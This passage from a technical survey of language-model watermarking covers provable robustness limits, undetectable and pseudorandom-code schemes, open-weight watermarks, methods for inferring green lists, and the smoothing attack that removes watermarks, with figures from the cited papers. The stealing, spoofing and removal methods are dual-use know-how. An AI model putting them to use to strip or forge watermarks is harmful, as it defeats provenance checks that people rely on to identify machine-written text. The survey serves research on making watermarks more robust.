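The limit on how many edits a watermark can survive rises when the model has more choice. If four words are equally likely at each position, an editor may have to change 75% of the tokens to make them all the same, and with a hundred words 99%. If the model has a choice between two words at only a tenth of the positions, changing 5% is enough. Golowich and Moitra point out that when the share of positions with a choice shrinks toward zero, an editor can overwrite all of them and remove the entropy. These arguments don't use undetectability, so they apply to green-list watermarks too. They also place no condition on the quality of the edited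 text, so they allow edits that make it useless, such as turning it into 200 copies of "Zero".

### Undetectable watermarks

Formally, a watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the watermarked model from the original noticeably better than by chance. The tester can send any prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. Cryptographers define "efficient" and "noticeably" using a security parameter λ (lambda), which is roughly the length of the key. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1 divided by any power of λ.

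Being distortion-free is a much weaker property than undetectability. Golowich and Moitra give the example of a model that outputs random bit strings and an operator who draws one random string as the key and returns it in reply to every request. Averaged over keys, each answer has exactly the right distribution, yet anyone who has seen one answer knows all the others. Undetectability rules this out. It also rules out any loss of quality that a computer could measure efficiently, since the measurement could be used to distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked text.

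Christ and colleagues built the first undetectable scheme, which starts watermarking only after a response has accumulated enough entropy. The software generates the start of the response with ordinary randomness and adds up the empirical entropy, which it calculates from the next-token distributions. Once the total reaches a threshold, the passage is so unlikely to recur that it can safely serve as the seed for choosing later tokens. A response that never reaches the threshold stays unwatermarked.

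Their guarantee covers any unchanged stretch of L symbols whose empirical entropy is at least on the order of λ√L bits. The requirement grows with √L because the signal has to exceed chance variation, as with z-scores. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) puts the requirement at about 11.5·λ·√L bits. The scheme encodes text in binary, and with λ = 128, a common key length, even a perfectly random sequence would have to be about 2.2 million bits long to qualify. This figure comes from a worst-case proof and probably overstates what a detector needs in practice, but it means the theorem does not cover text as short as an essay.

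Longer texts eventually qualify, because empirical entropy grows roughly in proportion to length. Christ and colleagues cite linguistic research for this and confirm it in popular models' responses. The greater weakness is that the stretch must be unchanged, and an editor who replaces one word in twenty with a synonym leaves no long stretch intact.

### Hiding an error-correcting code in the text

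An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols are wrong. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn introduced codes whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. This is hard because the structure that makes errors correctable could also reveal that the bits aren't random. A watermark needs to encode only one message, that it is present.

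Their key is a list of parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the codeword whose bits should add up to an even number. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies every check and then flips some of its bits at random. To detect a codeword, the operator counts how many checks hold. About half hold for an unrelated string, and more than half for a codeword.

The proof that codewords look random assumes that Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of telling noisy parities of a secret string from random bits, is hard. Christ and Gunn either assume that LPN is hard even for algorithms that run much longer than the usual definition allows, or add a second assumption about hidden parity checks. The checks can't be too short, because an outsider could find short ones by trying every combination of positions.

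To embed a codeword in binary text, the software uses the codeword's bits in place of the random numbers that normally decide each output bit. Suppose the model gives 1 a probability q of at most 1/2. If the code bit is 0, the software writes 0. If the code bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 2q and 0 otherwise. The code bits look like fair coin flips, so a 1 still appears with probability q. The written bit matches the code bit with probability 1/2 + q, which rises from chance level at q = 0 to certainty at q = 1/2.

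Low entropy therefore corrupts the codeword before anyone edits the text. The table shows the effect for checks that each cover five positions, excluding the noise the encoder adds on purpose. A check holds when an even number of its bits are wrong, which happens with probability 1/2 + (2q)⁵/2.

| Probability of the rarer bit (q) | Bits that miss the codeword | Checks that hold | Checks needed to exceed chance by 4 standard deviations |
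|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 66% | about 150 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 54% | about 2,600 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 50.5% | about 150,000 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 50.02% | about 160 million |

The codeword has to be longer than the number of checks, so the last column also gives a rough minimum text length in bits. Random edits weaken the watermark in the same way as low entropy. If q is 0.4 and an editor flips a quarter of the bits at random, detection is as hard as it would be at q = 0.2 without any edits.

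Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Christ and Gunn suggest, as one option, writing each token as a string of about 16 bits and embedding the codeword in those bits. The entropy needed per token then grows with the length of the string, which is logarithmic in the vocabulary size. The robustness guarantee also becomes much less meaningful, because replacing one word changes a cluster of bits at once.

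Mazor, Morgan and Pass's scheme works on whole tokens. A secret hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. At each position, the software draws two candidates from the next-token distribution, much like a single match in a SynthID-Text tournament. If their bits differ, the software writes the candidate whose bit matches the code bit. If their bits are the same, it picks one at random.

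If the chosen token has an empirical entropy of at least 1 bit, its probability is at most one half. The other candidate is then a different token at least half of the time, and two different tokens have different bits half of the time. The code therefore determines at least a quarter of these choices. In the rest, the token's bit matches the code's by chance half of the time, so the overall match rate is at least 5/8. If a share δ of all tokens have this much entropy and the others have none, the error rate is about 1/2 − δ/8. With δ = 0.2, 47.5% of the bits are wrong before any editing. A long enough text can still carry the watermark, because a pseudorandom code can in principle correct any fixed error rate below one half.

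### Comparing the requirements

Insertions and deletions are harder to correct than substitutions because they shift every later symbol. Golowich and Moitra avoid this with a large alphabet in which each symbol stands for a position in a binary codeword. The codeword 01101 has ones in positions 2, 3 and 5, so it is written as the symbols 2, 3 and 5, in any order. Deleting a symbol turns a 1 into a 0, and inserting one can turn a 0 into a 1, so an ordinary substitution-correcting code can correct both.

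This code survives almost any share of edits, even when an adversary chooses them, but embedding it in text removes most of that tolerance. The watermark withstands a share of edits proportional to the square of the entropy rate, which is the text's entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible. Text that averages 3.2 nats per token with a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy rate of about 0.3. At that rate, the theorem guarantees robustness to at most about one edit per 9,600 tokens, and only if the vocabulary exceeds 10⁸⁰ tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest enlarging the vocabulary by treating groups of consecutive tokens as single symbols.

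| Scheme | Entropy required | Changes it provably survives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | About λ√L bits in a stretch of L symbols | Any changes outside that stretch, none inside it | One-way functions exist |
| *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* | A constant amount per bit of encoded text, so on the order of log(vocabulary size) per token | Random flips of just under half of the bits; also random deletions if the text is varied enough | Strong form of LPN, or LPN plus hidden parity checks |
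| Golowich and Moitra | A constant fraction of log(vocabulary size) per token, with a very large vocabulary | A small share of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary | Functions that read only a few input bits can look random |
| *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, random edits | 1 bit at a constant share of tokens in a long stretch | Random replacement of just under half of the tokens; also random deletions for "natural" prompts | Same as for *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* |
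| *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, adversarial edits | 1 bit at a constant share of tokens across the whole output | A very small share of edits chosen by an adversary | "Permuted codes" conjecture |

The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, is the weakest assumption in the table, and nearly all of cryptography depends on it. The permuted codes conjecture is a newer, non-standard assumption that noisy codewords of certain codes look random after a secret permutation shuffles their symbols.

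### Random edits, adversarial edits and the emoji example

The low entropy requirement in the 2026 work of Mazor, Morgan and Pass applies mainly to random edits. In their model, an editor decides in advance how to replace each word in the vocabulary, for example with a list of synonyms, and then replaces randomly chosen occurrences. This describes a crude automatic rewriter fairly well, but not an adversarial editor, who reads the text first and picks the places where a change does the most damage.

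Random replacement leaves some signal because it can damage only the tokens that the code decided. The other tokens match their code bits half of the time, before and after replacement. Let c be the share of tokens that the code decided, which is at least δ/4. If the editor replaces 40% of the tokens and every decided token that is replaced changes from a match to an error, the error rate is still 0.1·c below one half.

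This margin can be tiny. With one-bit choices at a fifth of the positions, c may be only 0.05, which gives an error rate of 49.5%. Detecting the codeword with five-position checks would then take more than 10²¹ checks and an even longer text. The theorem proves that robust watermarking of low-entropy text is possible in principle, but it has no direct use when the text must be this long.

If every position had its own hash function, deleting one token would misalign all the later ones, so the scheme uses the same function for an entire codeword. Repeated words then produce repeated errors. In the Zero and One text, the function gives both words the same bit half of the time, and when it does, the codeword is lost. The scheme therefore draws a new function for each codeword, and recovering any one codeword is enough.

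The known binary codes that can correct a large share of random deletions handle only random errors, and repeated words make the errors non-random. Mazor, Morgan and Pass therefore prove their result on deletions only for "natural" prompts. A prompt is natural if, after embedding and random replacement, every token has the same probability of mismatching its code bit, independently of the others.

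The emoji example, in which the model writes an emoji after every word, is a version of the filler-symbol trick described earlier. It fails this condition because the error rate alternates from token to token. Each emoji is certain to appear, so it matches its code bit only half of the time, while the words around it match more often. Mazor, Morgan and Pass note that an operator can easily adapt schemes like theirs to this regular pattern. It is less clear what to do if the model scatters the emojis at random or writes far more emojis than words.

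Ordinary prose fails the condition as well. Stock phrases and standard openings have less entropy than the text around them, and each word affects the next. Mazor, Morgan and Pass themselves call a perfectly natural prompt "rather unrealistic", and Golowich and Moitra object that the similar assumption made by Christ and Gunn contradicts decades of linguistics. Unlike the result on deletions, the result on random replacements does not need this assumption.

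*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* guarantees that a watermark survives adversarial edits only when the edited share of the text stays below a limit. This limit scales roughly with the fourth power of δ, so halving the share of one-bit choices lowers it about sixteenfold. The entropy must also be spread across the whole output, because an adversary could otherwise destroy the one stretch that has it. It remains an open question whether a watermark can survive a large share of deletions in low-entropy text without the natural-prompt assumption.

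### Watermarks in open model weights

All of these schemes assume that the operator runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can replace the watermarking software with ordinary sampling and lose nothing. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) puts the watermark in the weights instead. The scheme adds a small random number to each token's bias, a constant that the model's last layer adds to that token's logit. The numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε (epsilon), and the full list of them is the key. The effect is similar to a fixed green list in which some tokens are boosted more than others.

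A detector with access to the weights compares the changes in the biases with the key. A detector with only text adds up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in that text. The total should be near zero for unrelated text and positive for watermarked text, because the model uses tokens with raised biases more often.

With a vocabulary of n tokens, removing the watermark from the weights requires a change nearly √n times as large as the watermark, which is dozens of times as large for a vocabulary of 50,000. The attacker doesn't know which direction leads to the original biases, and in 50,000 dimensions a random step moves almost no distance along any particular direction. A change big enough to cross the detection threshold therefore takes the biases far from their original values, and the theorem measures lost quality by this distance.

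The proof assumes that after seeing the watermarked biases, the attacker knows only that the original biases are normally distributed around the watermarked values. An attacker who has a copy of the original model, or who knows that its biases were all zero, can restore them.

Detecting the watermark from text requires further assumptions. One is that the attacker changes only the last-layer biases and does not greatly alter the softmax denominator. Another is that the key's values for the distinct tokens in the response behave as if they were independent. The response must also contain enough distinct tokens. At a constant fraction of them, the plausible choices must have similar probabilities, and these must stay close to the original model's. Code and factual answers often fail this entropy condition.

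Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens from two OPT models. With ε of at least 0.5, the detector found at least 80% of the watermarked responses from OPT-1.3B that had 20 or more distinct tokens. For OPT-6.7B with ε of at least 0.6, the detection rate stayed above 80% after an attacker added random noise as large as the watermark. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, another language model scored the quality of the responses at 0 out of 100, but the detector still found at least half of them.

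These rates were measured, and the theorem guarantees much less for responses of this length. It bounds the share of missed responses by exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, this bound becomes meaningful only at about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

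## What the ranking of tokens reveals about a secret watermark

An attacker has to infer the green lists from the model's outputs before using them for removal or spoofing. Entropy affects how easily they can do this, because the watermark's bias changes the order of two tokens only if their probabilities are close enough.

### When the bias changes the order

Suppose a red token has probability p(r) and a green token has a lower probability p(g). The bias multiplies the ratio of green to red by exp(δ), so the green token overtakes the red one exactly when

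ln(p(r) / p(g)) < δ.

The watermark never changes the order of two tokens of the same color. With δ = 2, a green token moves ahead of a red one if its original probability is more than about 14% of the red token's. If the red token has a probability of 0.4 and the green one 0.3, the log ratio is 0.29, which is below δ, so they swap. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the log ratio is 3.86 and the red token stays first. No token can overtake one with an original probability above 0.88, because all the others together have less than 0.12.

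In a peaked distribution, the most likely token ranks first whether it is red or green, so an outsider who sees only that token learns nothing about the green list. The list does determine which token ranks first when the distribution is flat.

An outsider who sees more than the top token can learn something even from a peaked distribution. If a red token has probability 0.95, another red token 0.03, and a green token 0.02, the watermark moves the green token from third place to second. A service that returns the probabilities of the runners-up exposes this swap. Sampled text also contains evidence, because the watermark raises the green token's probability from 0.02 to 0.13, making it appear more than six times as often as it would without the watermark.

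### How much each token leaks

The evidence in an average observation is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to put a price on detectability. With the actual green mass G in place of γ, and G′ for the green mass after the bias, the leak per token is

δG′ − ln(1 + G(exp(δ) − 1)).

By a standard result in statistics, the chance of mistaking ordinary text for watermarked text falls roughly as exp(−n × leak), where n is the number of observations. The last column of the table gives the resulting estimate of how many observations it takes to reduce that chance to 1% when δ = 2.

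| Green mass without the watermark | Green mass with it | Leak per token | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 nats | about 14 |
| 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.04 nats | about 115 |
| 0.995 | 0.9993 | 0.003 nats | about 1,550 |

The last two rows describe a position where one token has a probability of 0.99 and half of the remaining probability is on green tokens. If the likely token is red, the bias makes the rare green alternatives about seven times as common, which an observer can eventually notice. If it is green, the bias has almost no probability left to move from red tokens to green ones. The average leak over the two cases is about a fifteenth of the leak at G = 0.5.

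These numbers apply to someone who already has a particular list to test and knows the model's original probabilities. A real attacker has neither and must work out the color of thousands of tokens, each of which needs its own observations.

Distortion-free watermarks leak too, because an attacker faces a single key. Under the plain Gumbel watermark, that key and the context fix the choice, so seeing token v leaks −ln p(v) nats, and the average over keys is the Shannon entropy. An even choice between two tokens leaks 0.69 nats, compared with an average of 0.16 for a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. This matters in practice because the watermarks in production systems are mostly distortion-free, according to Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

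### Comparing token frequencies with ordinary text

The simplest way to estimate a green list is to count tokens. Rastogi and Pruthi (2024), in *Revisiting the Robustness of Watermarking to Paraphrasing Attacks*, did this for LLaMA-7B with a single fixed list, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. They compared each token's share of the watermarked text with its share of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They classified a token as green if its share of the watermarked text was higher by at least one in a million, and as red otherwise.

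Where the distribution is nearly flat, these settings multiply the frequency of green tokens by 1.76 and that of red tokens by 0.24. In 200,000 tokens of output, a token that normally makes up one in a thousand should appear about 350 times if it is green and 48 times if it is red. A token that normally makes up one in a million will probably not appear, whatever its color.

The results follow this pattern, as the table shows for one million tokens of output. Precision is the share of tokens classified as green that really were green, and recall is the share of green tokens that the method found.

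| Watermark and way of counting | Precision | Recall | Red tokens mistaken for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all vocabulary tokens count equally | 0.89 | 0.48 | 5% |
| Fixed list, tokens weighted by how often the model uses them | 0.96 | 0.92 | 9% |
| Semantic list, tokens weighted by use | 0.88 | 0.80 | 24% |

The method misses half of the green list because it classifies every unseen token as red. This hardly helps the operator, since the missed tokens are mostly rare ones that seldom matter in real text. Rastogi and Pruthi therefore argue that weighting tokens by how often they are used gives a more accurate measure of security. With this weighting, 200,000 tokens were enough for the method to reach an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) above 0.8.

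Counting also can't separate the watermark's effect from the model's usual word choices. If a model uses "crucial" more often than human writers do, the word will look green even without a watermark. With the factors of 1.76 and 0.24, a red token looks green if the model would use it more than 4.2 times as often as people do without the watermark, and a green token looks red if the model would use it less than 57% as often. These margins nearly vanish for words that occur mainly in predictable places. The watermark multiplies the frequency of a token with a probability of 0.99 by 0.97 if it is red and 1.004 if it is green, so even a slight difference between the model's usual word choices and people's outweighs the watermark.

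Language models rank possible next words differently from people. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared model rankings with the words people supplied when asked to continue a sentence. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 means identical order, and the models consistently ranked people's common answers too low.

Errors caused by natural preferences should fall mostly on words the model uses often. The LLaMA-7B results fit this, because the share of red tokens mistaken for green rises from 5% to 9% when weighted by use, but for Mistral 7B it stays at 5%. Rastogi and Pruthi also replaced the web pages with news articles and got almost the same accuracy. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one collection of human text, but the model still differs from human writers.

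### Comparing pairs of tokens

An attacker who can choose the prompts doesn't need the human baseline. *DE-MARK* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) asks the watermarked model to choose at random between two options that share the same context and end in different tokens. This request creates entropy, because an unwatermarked model should give each option a probability of about 0.5. The attacker then calculates the log ratio of the two probabilities. The softmax denominator cancels, so the log ratio is δ if only the first token is green, −δ if only the second is green and 0 if they have the same color.

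Real models are sensitive to the order of the options, so Chen and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. They prove that the log ratio is an unbiased estimate of δ for tokens of different colors, provided that the remaining error is symmetric around zero. A lasting preference for a particular token violates this condition, and repeating the question does not remove that preference.

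Comparing each token with many others limits the errors caused by the model's natural preferences. The final scoring rule gives full weight to a log ratio equal to the estimated δ and half weight to one that is half or twice as large. Suppose half of the comparison tokens are green, and the model has no preferences among them but naturally prefers a certain red token by a log ratio of 0.5. With δ = 2, that token's log ratio is −1.5 against green tokens and 0.5 against other red ones. These count as −0.75 and 0.25, so the total is negative and the method classifies the token correctly. The classification fails only when the natural preference exceeds δ/2, which is a probability ratio of 2.7 at δ = 2 but only 1.6 at δ = 1. This helps explain why the method estimates strong biases well and weak ones poorly.

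Chen and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a context width of 3. It identified the color of about 87% of tokens when the model's probabilities were visible, and 86% when the attacker had to estimate them from ten samples. When they applied it to candidate tokens while removing the watermark from generated text, accuracy was 85–87% for Llama 3.1 8B, 81% for Llama 3.2 3B and 74% for Mistral 7B. Most errors were green tokens that the method missed. For Mistral, about 92% of the tokens it classified as green were green, but it found only about 70% of the green tokens.

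The attacker can use the same comparisons to find the context width. The attacker shortens the fixed context one token at a time and checks whether the tokens' scores keep their signs. The signs stay consistent as long as the context includes every token that affects the list, and agreement drops once it leaves one out, because the list then changes. This worked for all four widths tested, from 1 to 7.

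The attack requires many queries. Comparing every pair among 50 tokens, in both orders, takes 2,450 prompts for a single context. If the attacker needs ten samples per prompt, the total is 24,500 replies.

### Fixed lists and lists that change with context

With a fixed list, every token in every output is evidence about the same rule. A wider context splits the evidence among more lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating every list by brute force takes on the order of

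|V|^(1 + h)

tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the context width. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 50,000 tokens for a fixed list, 2.5 billion at width 1 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at width 3.

An attacker doesn't need every list, because a few contexts account for much of any text. In a million tokens of output, a word that makes up 1% of the text provides 10,000 observations of what follows it. A three-word phrase that occurs 20 times provides only 20, enough to determine the color of a few words at most. Predictable phrases are even less useful, because the next token is nearly certain and reveals very little about the list.

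A wide context therefore protects well against someone who only collects text, but less well against someone who can query the model, as the results of Chen and colleagues at width 3 show. Such an attacker can fix one context and query the model with it thousands of times, although they have to start again for every new context.

A watermark's list of favored tokens may change very little even when it is designed to vary with context. Rastogi and Pruthi tested a semantic watermark that uses a neural network to choose the favored tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text. On text unlike its training data, the network favored nearly the same tokens whatever the context, so a single frequency count recovered much of the rule. Another semantic scheme, Adaptive Text Watermark, varied its list more on unfamiliar text and resisted the attack better.

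Operators can also make frequency counts less informative by using several keys. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest choosing one key at random for each response and arranging the lists so that every token is green under exactly half of the keys. A token's average frequency over many responses then no longer depends on its color. The detector has to test every key, which requires a somewhat stricter threshold for each test. But all the tokens in one response share a key, so an attacker could in principle look for words that tend to be common in the same responses.

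### When a reference model helps

A reference model can replace human text as the baseline. For two tokens a and b, the attacker takes the log ratio of their probabilities under the watermarked model and subtracts the same log ratio under the reference model. The result is δ, −δ or 0, depending on the tokens' colors, plus the difference there would be without the watermark. If that difference is larger than δ/2 in either direction, the attacker may misjudge the colors. With δ = 2, the reference model's probability ratio therefore has to be within a factor of about 2.7 of the ratio the watermarked model would have without the watermark.

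*Watermark Smoothing Attacks against Language Models*, the July 2024 version of the smoothing paper by Chang, Hassani and Shokri, treats the two models as ranking schemes. It compares each token's position in the two rankings and averages the difference over many prefixes. All the prefixes end in the same h tokens, so the green list stays the same while the subject changes. With h = 2, for example, two unrelated questions that both end in "in 2010" would work. Disagreements that vary with the subject tend to cancel, leaving the watermark's shift and any preference that the target model has everywhere, which the average cannot distinguish from a watermark.

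The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen green token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen red one. An AUC of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For a fixed list in Llama-2-7B, with the much smaller TinyLlama as the reference, the AUC reached 0.97 after 3,000 prefixes. Ranks worked about as well as logits.

This attack needs much more access than counting words does. If a service returns only the five most likely tokens but lets users adjust the logits, recovering the full ranking of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens takes about 8,000 queries per prefix, or about 24 million for 3,000 prefixes.

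For OPT-6.7B, the AUC was 0.987 with a reference model of 125 million parameters, 0.978 with 350 million and 0.999 with 1.3 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that a reference model closer to the target gives better results. The largest model did best, but the 350-million-parameter model did worse than the smallest, so size alone doesn't reliably predict the AUC. With a fixed list and thousands of prefixes, even a weak reference model is good enough.

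The attack rests on the assumption that competent models broadly agree on the top tokens. Some studies have measured agreement between models for other purposes:

| Source | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) | Four models from different families | Rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 in how predictable they find whole texts |
| *The Imitation Game* (2026) | A base model and versions trained further on examples or by reinforcement learning | Same top token at 78.9% of positions after training on examples and 95.1% after reinforcement learning |
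| *Sparse but Critical* (2026) | Base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, only where they differ strongly | About 30% of the new top tokens were already first, and over 80% or 90%, depending on the training method, were in the top three |

The first result concerns whole texts, and a text can be predictable to two models that rank individual words differently. The other two results concern tokens, but they compare a base model with a model trained from it. *The Imitation Game* uses a method from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which looks up the trained model's top token in the base model's ranking. None of the three results compares token rankings from independent models. The requirement that a reference model rank tokens much as the target does is therefore derived, and experiments support it only indirectly.

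The most relevant evidence comes from *Nudging* (2024), which compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with versions trained to follow instructions. The two versions of each model agreed on the top token less often where the base model was less certain. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the training had substantially changed the preferred token.

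The watermark leaks most at the positions where a reference model is also most likely to differ from the watermarked model for other reasons. Averaging over many prefixes can overcome this problem for a fixed list or a common context, but for a rare context, the attacker may not have enough examples to separate the watermark from ordinary differences between the models.

### Adaptive stealing

An attacker who has only a collection of texts usually doesn't know which preceding tokens determine the list. Assuming too few tokens mixes different lists together, while assuming too many leaves too little data for each list. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep several hypotheses about which tokens matter and choose among them at every step.

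Three preceding tokens give eight hypotheses, because each token either matters or doesn't. For each hypothesis, the attacker calculates how much more often every token follows the relevant context in watermarked than in unwatermarked text. When writing new text, the attacker takes the 128 most likely next tokens from their own model and picks the hypothesis whose evidence is most concentrated on those tokens, giving more weight to tokens that often followed the same context in the watermarked text.

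Zhang and colleagues collected 10,000 watermarked texts of about 400 tokens from each target model. To test the stolen rules, they used them to write new text and ran the real detector on it. The AUC in the table is the chance that the detector scores such a text higher than an unwatermarked one. The target was Llama 3 8B with a green-list watermark.

| Token that determines the green list | Best single hypothesis | Equal average of all eight | Adaptive choice |
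|---|---|---|---|
| The preceding token | 0.997 | 0.821 | 0.907 |
| The second token back | 0.994 | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| The third token back | 0.993 | 0.825 | 0.886 |
| The fourth token back | 0.621 | 0.532 | 0.613 |
| Whichever of the last three has the lowest hash value | 0.940 | 0.850 | 0.941 |
| Whichever of the last three has the highest hash value | 0.875 | 0.730 | 0.846 |

An attacker who knows the right hypothesis does better than the adaptive method in most cases, but the adaptive method is useful because attackers usually don't know which hypothesis is right. Averaged over all six watermarks, the adaptive method reached 0.843, modestly better than the 0.818 for the best single hypothesis used throughout. The equal average reached 0.765.

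In each of these watermarks, a single token determines the list, so there are only as many lists as tokens in the vocabulary, and the attacker has to find out where that token is. The high scores therefore don't show that wide contexts are easy to learn. When the token was four positions back, outside the attacker's window of three, the attacker learned little. The attacker could widen the window, but this would double the number of hypotheses and leave less data for the most specific ones.

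SynthID-Text, which combines all the tokens in its context, was harder to learn than the green-list watermark. In the same set of experiments, the adaptive method reached an AUC of 0.63 to 0.73 against SynthID-Text and 0.89 to 0.92 against the green-list watermark. The earlier stealing method of Jovanović and colleagues reached 0.59 to 0.64 and 0.74 to 0.77, respectively. Against the green-list watermark, the adaptive method needed 2,000 texts to match what the earlier method achieved with 10,000.

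The results also depend on which model the attacker writes with. In attacks on Llama 3 8B, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged at least 90% of the forgeries written with Llama 3 8B itself but only 47–48% of those written with Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared vocabulary, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because OPT-1.3B has a different vocabulary from Llama and the detector still flagged 83–88% of its forgeries. A small model like OPT-1.3B probably spreads its probability over more tokens, which would make it easier for the stolen rule to change which tokens it picks.

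All of these methods assume that the attacker cannot use the detector. Milis and colleagues point out that a detector returning a score for each token would reveal the rule directly. A detector that returns only a p-value for the whole text (the chance of a signal at least this strong in unwatermarked text) reveals nearly as much, because an attacker can add a token, see how the p-value changes and estimate that token's score. The text does not have to come from the watermarked model, so the model's low entropy does not protect the rule from this attack.

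## Removing a watermark where the model is uncertain

An attacker who only wants to remove a watermark can usually skip estimating the green list, which takes thousands of texts or queries. The detector tests whether the chosen tokens are linked to the secret key. A token drawn without the key has no such link, whether it is green or red, so the attacker only has to decide which tokens to redraw.

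In the 200-token text from earlier, half of the positions have nearly flat token distributions, and the other half each have a token with probability 0.99. The flat half supplies about 38 of the 40 surplus green tokens, so an attacker who makes fresh draws at those 100 positions lowers the expected z from 5.6 to about 0.25. This does little harm to the text because many tokens fit there. A different token would usually be a mistake at the other 100 positions, but the attacker can leave those unchanged.

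### The smoothing attack

Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send the watermarked model a prompt with a partial answer and see the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens. The attacker uses these probabilities to roughly estimate the model's confidence. The attacker then writes a new answer one token at a time, sampling each token from a mixture of the watermarked model's distribution and that of a small, unwatermarked reference model. The weight on the watermarked model rises with its confidence, so tokens come mostly from the reference model where the watermarked model is uncertain.

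If the watermarked model has weight w at some position, mixing reduces the expected gain there to w times its original value, because the reference model picks green tokens only at the chance rate. The table applies this to 200-token green-list texts with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, assuming for simplicity that the weight equals the confidence.

| Distribution at every position | Weight on the watermarked model | Expected z before | Expected z after |
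|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of equally likely tokens | about 0 | 10.8 | about 0 |
| Four equally likely tokens | 0.25 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 0.50 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| One token at 0.90, many rare ones | 0.81 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| One token at 0.99, many rare ones | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strongest watermarks lose the most. The surviving signal comes mainly from moderately predictable positions, where the attack keeps most of the original distribution and the bias can still affect which token is chosen. Using a wider context to compute the green lists doesn't change this. Each edit to finished text disrupts the scores of neighboring tokens, but in this attack the watermarked model computes each green list from the smoothed text generated so far.

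An attacker doesn't need a reference model to remove a distortion-free watermark if the service reports the token probabilities from before the keyed draw. The attacker can sample from those probabilities again with ordinary random numbers, which is how the unwatermarked model generates text.

Chang and colleagues tested the attack on ten watermarking schemes. The targets were five OPT models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B. The reference model had 125 million parameters for the OPT models, 1 billion for Llama and 500 million for Qwen2. Each target model continued the first 30 tokens of 100 web texts from the C4 collection for 200 tokens. The attacker saw the ten most likely tokens at each position. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase the watermarked texts. The table gives the share of texts that the detector still flagged at a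 false positive rate below 1%. Without an attack, it flagged 83% to 100%.

| Watermark | OPT-1.3B, paraphrased | OPT-1.3B, smoothed | Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrased | Llama 3.1 8B, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, context width 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Unigram (a fixed green list) | 53% | 5% | 54% | 24% |
| UPV (a trained network picks the green list) | 34% | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| SWEET (bias only where entropy is high) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4% |
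| Unbiased (a distortion-free reweighting) | 3% | 27% | 2% | 5% |
| SynthID-Text | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gumbel | 13% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

Each percentage comes from 100 texts, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When Chang and colleagues compared model sizes, 4% of the smoothed green-list texts from the same OPT-1.3B remained detectable. The effect is still far too large to be due to chance. SWEET is no more robust than the ordinary green list, because it puts the signal where smoothing replaces tokens.

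Among the Llama results, Unigram on Llama 3.1 8B was the most resistant to removal. Giving the reference model much more weight reduced the share of detectable texts from 24% to 12%, but no lower. Tokens kept from the watermarked model therefore probably don't account for all the remaining detections. Unigram's green list is fixed, so a word has the same color every time it occurs. Smoothed texts are repetitive and can therefore contain many green tokens by chance.

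The attack takes one query per token, plus a few hundred beforehand to find the range of the model's confidence. On two graphics cards, generating a smoothed text took 6.5 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for a watermarked one. A provider can block the attack in this form by returning text without probabilities. Returning only the most likely token and its probability is not enough, because the detector still missed 91% of the green-list texts and 82% of the Unigram texts from OPT-1.3B. Chang and colleagues object that developers need probabilities for debugging and for checking how sure a model is, and they note that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens.

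### Does a small reference model do any harm?

The attack relies on the claim that, at uncertain positions, a token from a much smaller model is no worse than one from the watermarked model. Chang and colleagues base this on total variation distances from the original OPT-1.3B. Where confidence was low, the 125-million-parameter model was about as far from the original as the green-list model was, and closer than the Gumbel and tournament models. The small model was farther away than any of the watermarked ones where confidence was high.

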